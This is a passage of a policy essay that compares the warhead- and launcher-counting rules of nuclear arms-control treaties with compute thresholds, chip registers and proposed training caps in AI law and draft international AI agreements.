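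China has long refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in the remarks China released before the summit, which may be a sign of flexibility or just an omission. If the three countries negotiate, deciding what to count will be harder than it was for the United States and Russia alone. China has a little over 600 warheads, so it has little reason to accept a rule that ignores the thousands the other two keep in storage.

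## What the treaty rules can teach AI law

Several writers compare AI with nuclear weapons. Baker examines how governments checked each other's compliance with nuclear agreements and asks whether inspectors could do the same for AI chips. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) models an international AI agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a chip agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites START, the INF Treaty and other agreements as precedents for its articles. These works mainly concern institutions and verification, while the comparisons below apply the treaties' counting rules to domestic AI law. The arguments below come from these writers only where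 they are named.

### Counting what can be observed

SALT I limited launchers because satellites could see them, although the warheads would do the damage. A compute threshold is the same kind of compromise, since legislators care about capability but compute is easier to measure. The draft treaty cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and argues that numerical limits prevent disputes over how to interpret vaguer language.

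Observation is harder for AI, however. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they occur. This is mainly a criticism of capability tests, but training compute is also harder to observe than a missile silo, because it has to be calculated from company records, while a silo can be photographed by satellite.

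AI chips are a better counterpart to launchers. They are physical objects with serial numbers, and a large model is of little use without them. Belfield adds that the supply chain for chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A government that wants the advantages of counting launchers should therefore keep a register of large computing clusters alongside its compute threshold.

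SALT I also shows how a proxy such as the number of launchers goes out of date. Both countries put more warheads on each missile while the number of launchers stayed the same. Better algorithms similarly get more capability from each unit of compute. SALT II therefore used flight tests to decide how to count each type of missile.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests updating compute thresholds in much the same way. A regulator would adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than any earlier model had needed. Suppose a new model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations matches the score of one that took 10^26 a year earlier. The regulator could then lower a threshold of 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25 for everyone.

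This method works less well for AI because developers do not share all their algorithms, whereas missiles of one type share a design. If only one company knew the more efficient algorithm, the lower threshold would also cover its rivals' weaker models. The regulator could wait until a second developer achieved a similar result, but it might miss some dangerous models in the meantime.

### Presuming capability or measuring it

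START counted every Trident missile as carrying eight warheads, however many it actually carried. The EU AI Act similarly presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Both rules are easy to apply but can be wrong about a particular missile or model. START seldom counted too few warheads, because it usually assigned each missile type the largest number tested. The AI Act's threshold, however, can miss a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, whose provider has no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model.

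To get a lower count under START, a country also had to remove warheads from a whole group of missiles or destroy launchers, whereas a provider under the EU's AI Act can seek an exemption by submitting arguments. The Act rightly puts the burden on the provider, but the Commission could follow the treaty more closely by granting exemptions only on evidence it can check, such as tests by its own staff.

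Testing the capabilities of every model would be the equivalent of New START's count of actual warheads. That count worked because inspectors could tally objects under covers without seeing their design. A capability test doesn't produce such a simple number, and testers may need weeks of access to a company's most valuable product.

New START combined the two methods, counting the warheads on missiles but assigning a fixed number to bombers. AI law could do the same. Suppose a developer has 40 versions of a model and testers examine the most capable one. The regulator could assign that version's results to all 40 and let the developer pay for a separate test of any version it thinks deserves a lower rating. This would save up to 39 rounds of testing. But unlike a missile, which has a fixed amount of room for warheads, a model can be trained to do something new, so the assigned result should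 lapse after a set amount of further training.

An attribution rule also keeps working when inspections stop, unlike New START's count of actual warheads. An AI regulator would face the same problem if a developer refused to admit testers, so a law that relies on test results needs a fallback. For example, it could presume from the compute total that the model is dangerous until the developer lets the testers in.

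### Models held in reserve

New START counted empty silos toward its limit of 800 because a country could fill them in a crisis. An unreleased model raises a similar concern, since its developer can release it at short notice. The treaty limited empty silos without calling them deployed, and SB 53 likewise imposes duties for internal use without calling it deployment. New York's original bill would have put release and internal use in one category. Separate categories are better because legislators can then require a public report for a release and a confidential one for internal use.

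The case for rules on non-deployed items is stronger for AI than for missiles, because a missile in storage does nothing until a crew loads it, while an unreleased model may already be writing software or training its successor. But a numerical limit like the treaty's would achieve little. A company limited to five unreleased models could still run thousands of copies of any one of them.

New START did not limit spare missiles, partly because they were of little use without launchers. AI models similarly need chips to run, but chips constrain developers much less. A company that uses 100,000 chips to serve customers can move some of them to an unreleased model without building anything.

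The treaty's record-keeping, with its declared sites and missile identifiers, is more useful. An AI law could require a similar entry for each unreleased model above the threshold, giving its training compute, the sites that hold its weights and whether staff are using it. The regulator would still not know whether the company had made another copy of a declared model.

The draft treaty would require such records for chips. Each country would register all clusters above a set size within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The draft cites START's exchange of site coordinates and diagrams as a precedent. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, much as START kept counting empty silos.

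### Why location does not settle a model's status

Inspectors could check a missile's status by looking, because it could only be in one place, such as a silo or a storage depot, whereas model weights can be in many places at once. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which would take about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. A definition of deployment based on where the weights are would therefore be easy to evade, and AI laws rightly base theirs on who has access instead.

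Withdrawing a model is also harder to prove than withdrawing a missile. A country that removed a missile could open the silo to show that it was empty, but a developer can show only that its public service has stopped, not that nobody is running a copy elsewhere. Barnett argues that even if a model's owner had deleted every copy, it could be infeasible to prove this to other countries.

A ban like the INF Treaty's, which required destroying existing missiles, would therefore be very hard to verify for models. The draft treaty mostly restricts training instead. It estimates that 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP existed in mid-2025, many of them with published weights. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

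New START counted a missile from the day it left its factory, and that rule is easier to adapt. Some AI duties could begin with a recorded event, such as the first saved version of the weights after training crosses the compute threshold. The developer could not then delay those duties by calling the model experimental. Security duties should start earlier, because someone could steal the weights before training ends.

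Physical status is still a workable test for chips. Under the draft treaty, if inspectors could not establish what some chips were being used for, they could confirm that those chips stayed switched off. It is much easier to check that a rack of chips has no power than to check that a file no longer exists anywhere.

### What a discount leaves out

New START's negotiators had good reason to assign each bomber a fixed number of warheads, but much less reason to make that number one. The Commission's rule on distillation has a similar fault, because it excludes all the compute used to train the teacher model. In the earlier example, the student's official total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP is about 12% of the computation behind it.

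Undercounting causes different problems under a cap than under a threshold. New START's bomber rule undercounted the warheads on bombers, which left room under the 1,550 limit for more warheads on missiles, so every bomber mattered. Leaving compute out of one model's count doesn't let an AI developer use more elsewhere, so it matters only if it keeps that model below the threshold. The 20% that Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out affects only models fairly close to the threshold. Excluding the teacher model's compute can leave out any amount, so it can also affect models far above the threshold.

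AI regulators also have less reason to use a crude discount, because a government can require a company to hand over its records, whereas the United States could not make Russia open its bunkers. If companies filed the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend, the regulator could see which exclusions had become important and change them.

### Rival states and regulated companies

The main objection to all these comparisons is that nuclear treaties cap the weapons of rival states, while AI laws impose duties on companies. The United States accepted a limit of 1,550 warheads because Russia accepted the same one. A company that publishes a safety report gets no such concession in return, and a threshold of 10^26 operations does not maintain a balance of power between rivals.

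Exceeding a limit also has different consequences. A country with 1,551 counted warheads after the deadline would have violated New START, but a developer whose model took slightly more than 10^26 operations to train has not broken the law and may only have to publish a report. AI legislators can therefore tolerate more error in the count. They can also correct a bad rule without the consent of the companies it covers, whereas neither the United States nor Russia could change the treaty's limits alone.

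Barnett recognises a related limit, which is that the monitoring needed to restrain AI development may not suit a system based mainly on legal liability or on companies reporting their safety results. California's SB 53 relies largely on reporting. Stationing inspectors in data centres would make little sense for a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents.

Despite this objection, drafters of both kinds of rule still have to specify what counts as one item, when it begins to count, how its status can change, and who declares the total. A company with a reason to stay below a threshold will look for gaps in those definitions, much as a rival government would.

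Treaties can also end up regulating companies. The draft treaty notes that the United States carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention partly through a 1998 statute and Commerce Department rules that bind private firms. Baker thinks AI agreements, like nuclear ones, will likely need to restrict both governments and corporations.

Belfield connects treaty rules to AI law most directly. He would start with domestic duties tied to compute, such as risk assessments before large training runs, reports on data centre use and approval before release. An international agency would then check how each country enforced them, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. If governments want to keep this option open, they should at least count compute the same way, because it would be hard to base a treaty on counts that put the same model at 9 × 10^25 operations in one country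 and 1.2 × 10^26 in another.

Belfield acknowledges that his plan depends on large training runs remaining necessary for the most advanced models. Better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken both the case for the plan and the comparison with launchers, because the equipment would no longer limit what its owner could do.

### International agreements that would set caps

Some proposed AI agreements come closer to arms control because they would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that give figures, including *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023).

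| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Other prohibition | Licence or monitoring required above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^24 FLOP | Further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP, or clusters of more than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | Not specified |
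| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | Computing speed above 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Computing speed above 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s |

The proposals are not independent evidence for any particular figure. Barnett helped write the first, and Koopmanschap helped write the second. All four also start from the view that the most advanced AI could be catastrophic, so they would impose much heavier burdens than a legislator who mainly wants better safety reports would accept.

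The strictest cap, 10^24 FLOP, is a thousandth of the loosest, 10^27. At Clark's early 2024 price, training runs of those sizes would cost about $700,000 and $700 million. The higher cap is roughly the size that Sacks associates with today's leading models, so it would mainly stop developers from training larger ones. The lower cap would rule out even new models well below the frontier. The draft treaty sets its cap at 10^24 partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, and it cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set limits that required countries to scrap ships they already had.

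An H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so the limits on computing speed can be expressed as numbers of chips. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for about 100 H100s or more and set a ceiling at about 10,000. Aguirre would set both limits ten times higher.

Together, the draft treaty's two monitoring levels would let a small laboratory train modest models without supervision but make it impractical to train a banned one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the draft's assumptions, they could complete 10^22 FLOP in a little over seven days but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

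The draft also has a stricter counting rule than any current AI law. It would count the operations actually performed in a run or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Like START's attribution rules, this errs towards overcounting. If one 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 operations at 32-bit precision would count as 1.2 × 10^24 and exceed the cap. The same number of 8-bit operations would still count as 6 × 10^23, so developers could not lower the total by using less precise numbers.

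The agreement treats existing models more simply than the EU's one-third rule does. Any training on a model created before the agreement took effect would count as post-training, whoever did it, and fall under the 10^23 cap. The definitions do not specify whether successive runs count together toward the cap, so a developer might try two runs of 9 × 10^22. Both would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could refuse the second.

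The training caps in the table limit the size of each training run, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the size of each explosion. They do not limit how many runs a country may carry out, so none of them works quite like START's limit on warheads. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes a budget for all the operations a developer may use in a given period, which is closer to START. A developer with a yearly budget of 10^24 operations could use it on one large run or a hundred smaller ones.

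Even a tight compute budget would leave room for research into better algorithms. The same study looked at how much computation past innovations needed. If the trend continues, about half of the innovations in 2028 would fit within a budget of 10^24 FLOP, not counting those that need almost no computation. This helps to explain why the draft treaty would also ban some AI research, whereas the nuclear treaties could limit launchers without banning research.

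The caps would also have to change as algorithms improved. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could immediately change a threshold for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. Both proposals are more flexible than New START, and both allow a threshold to be lowered, which the FRONTIER Act does not let its Under Secretary do.

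Enforcement would be hardest at the lowest thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten note that even a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Satellites would therefore be almost useless for finding clusters of 16, and inspectors would have to rely on sales records, domestic reporting rules and informants. According to the draft treaty itself, finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

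Unlike SALT I, the draft treaty sets its lowest limit according to what might be dangerous, even though compliance will be difficult to check. It also mentions the alternative of starting with data centres of more than 100,000 chips and moving down in stages. As a precedent, it cites the 1963 test ban, which left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. Starting with the largest sites would be more practical, but it would give a dishonest government more time to hide the smaller ones.

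Secure counters on chips are still years away. Ansari recommends using equipment that reveals tampering, as the IAEA does, instead of waiting for tamper-proof equipment. The draft treaty would use on-site inspectors until better technology was ready. It acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

Baker's history of nuclear verification gives some reason for optimism, because he finds no known major failures in the strongest inspection and monitoring systems. But an earlier IAEA system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. Current AI laws have much the same weakness, because they rely on what companies declare.

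All the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI and giving it the legal powers to close its gaps quickly. A domestic law could begin with compute records and a register of large clusters, which would help a regulator check declared totals even if no treaty followed.
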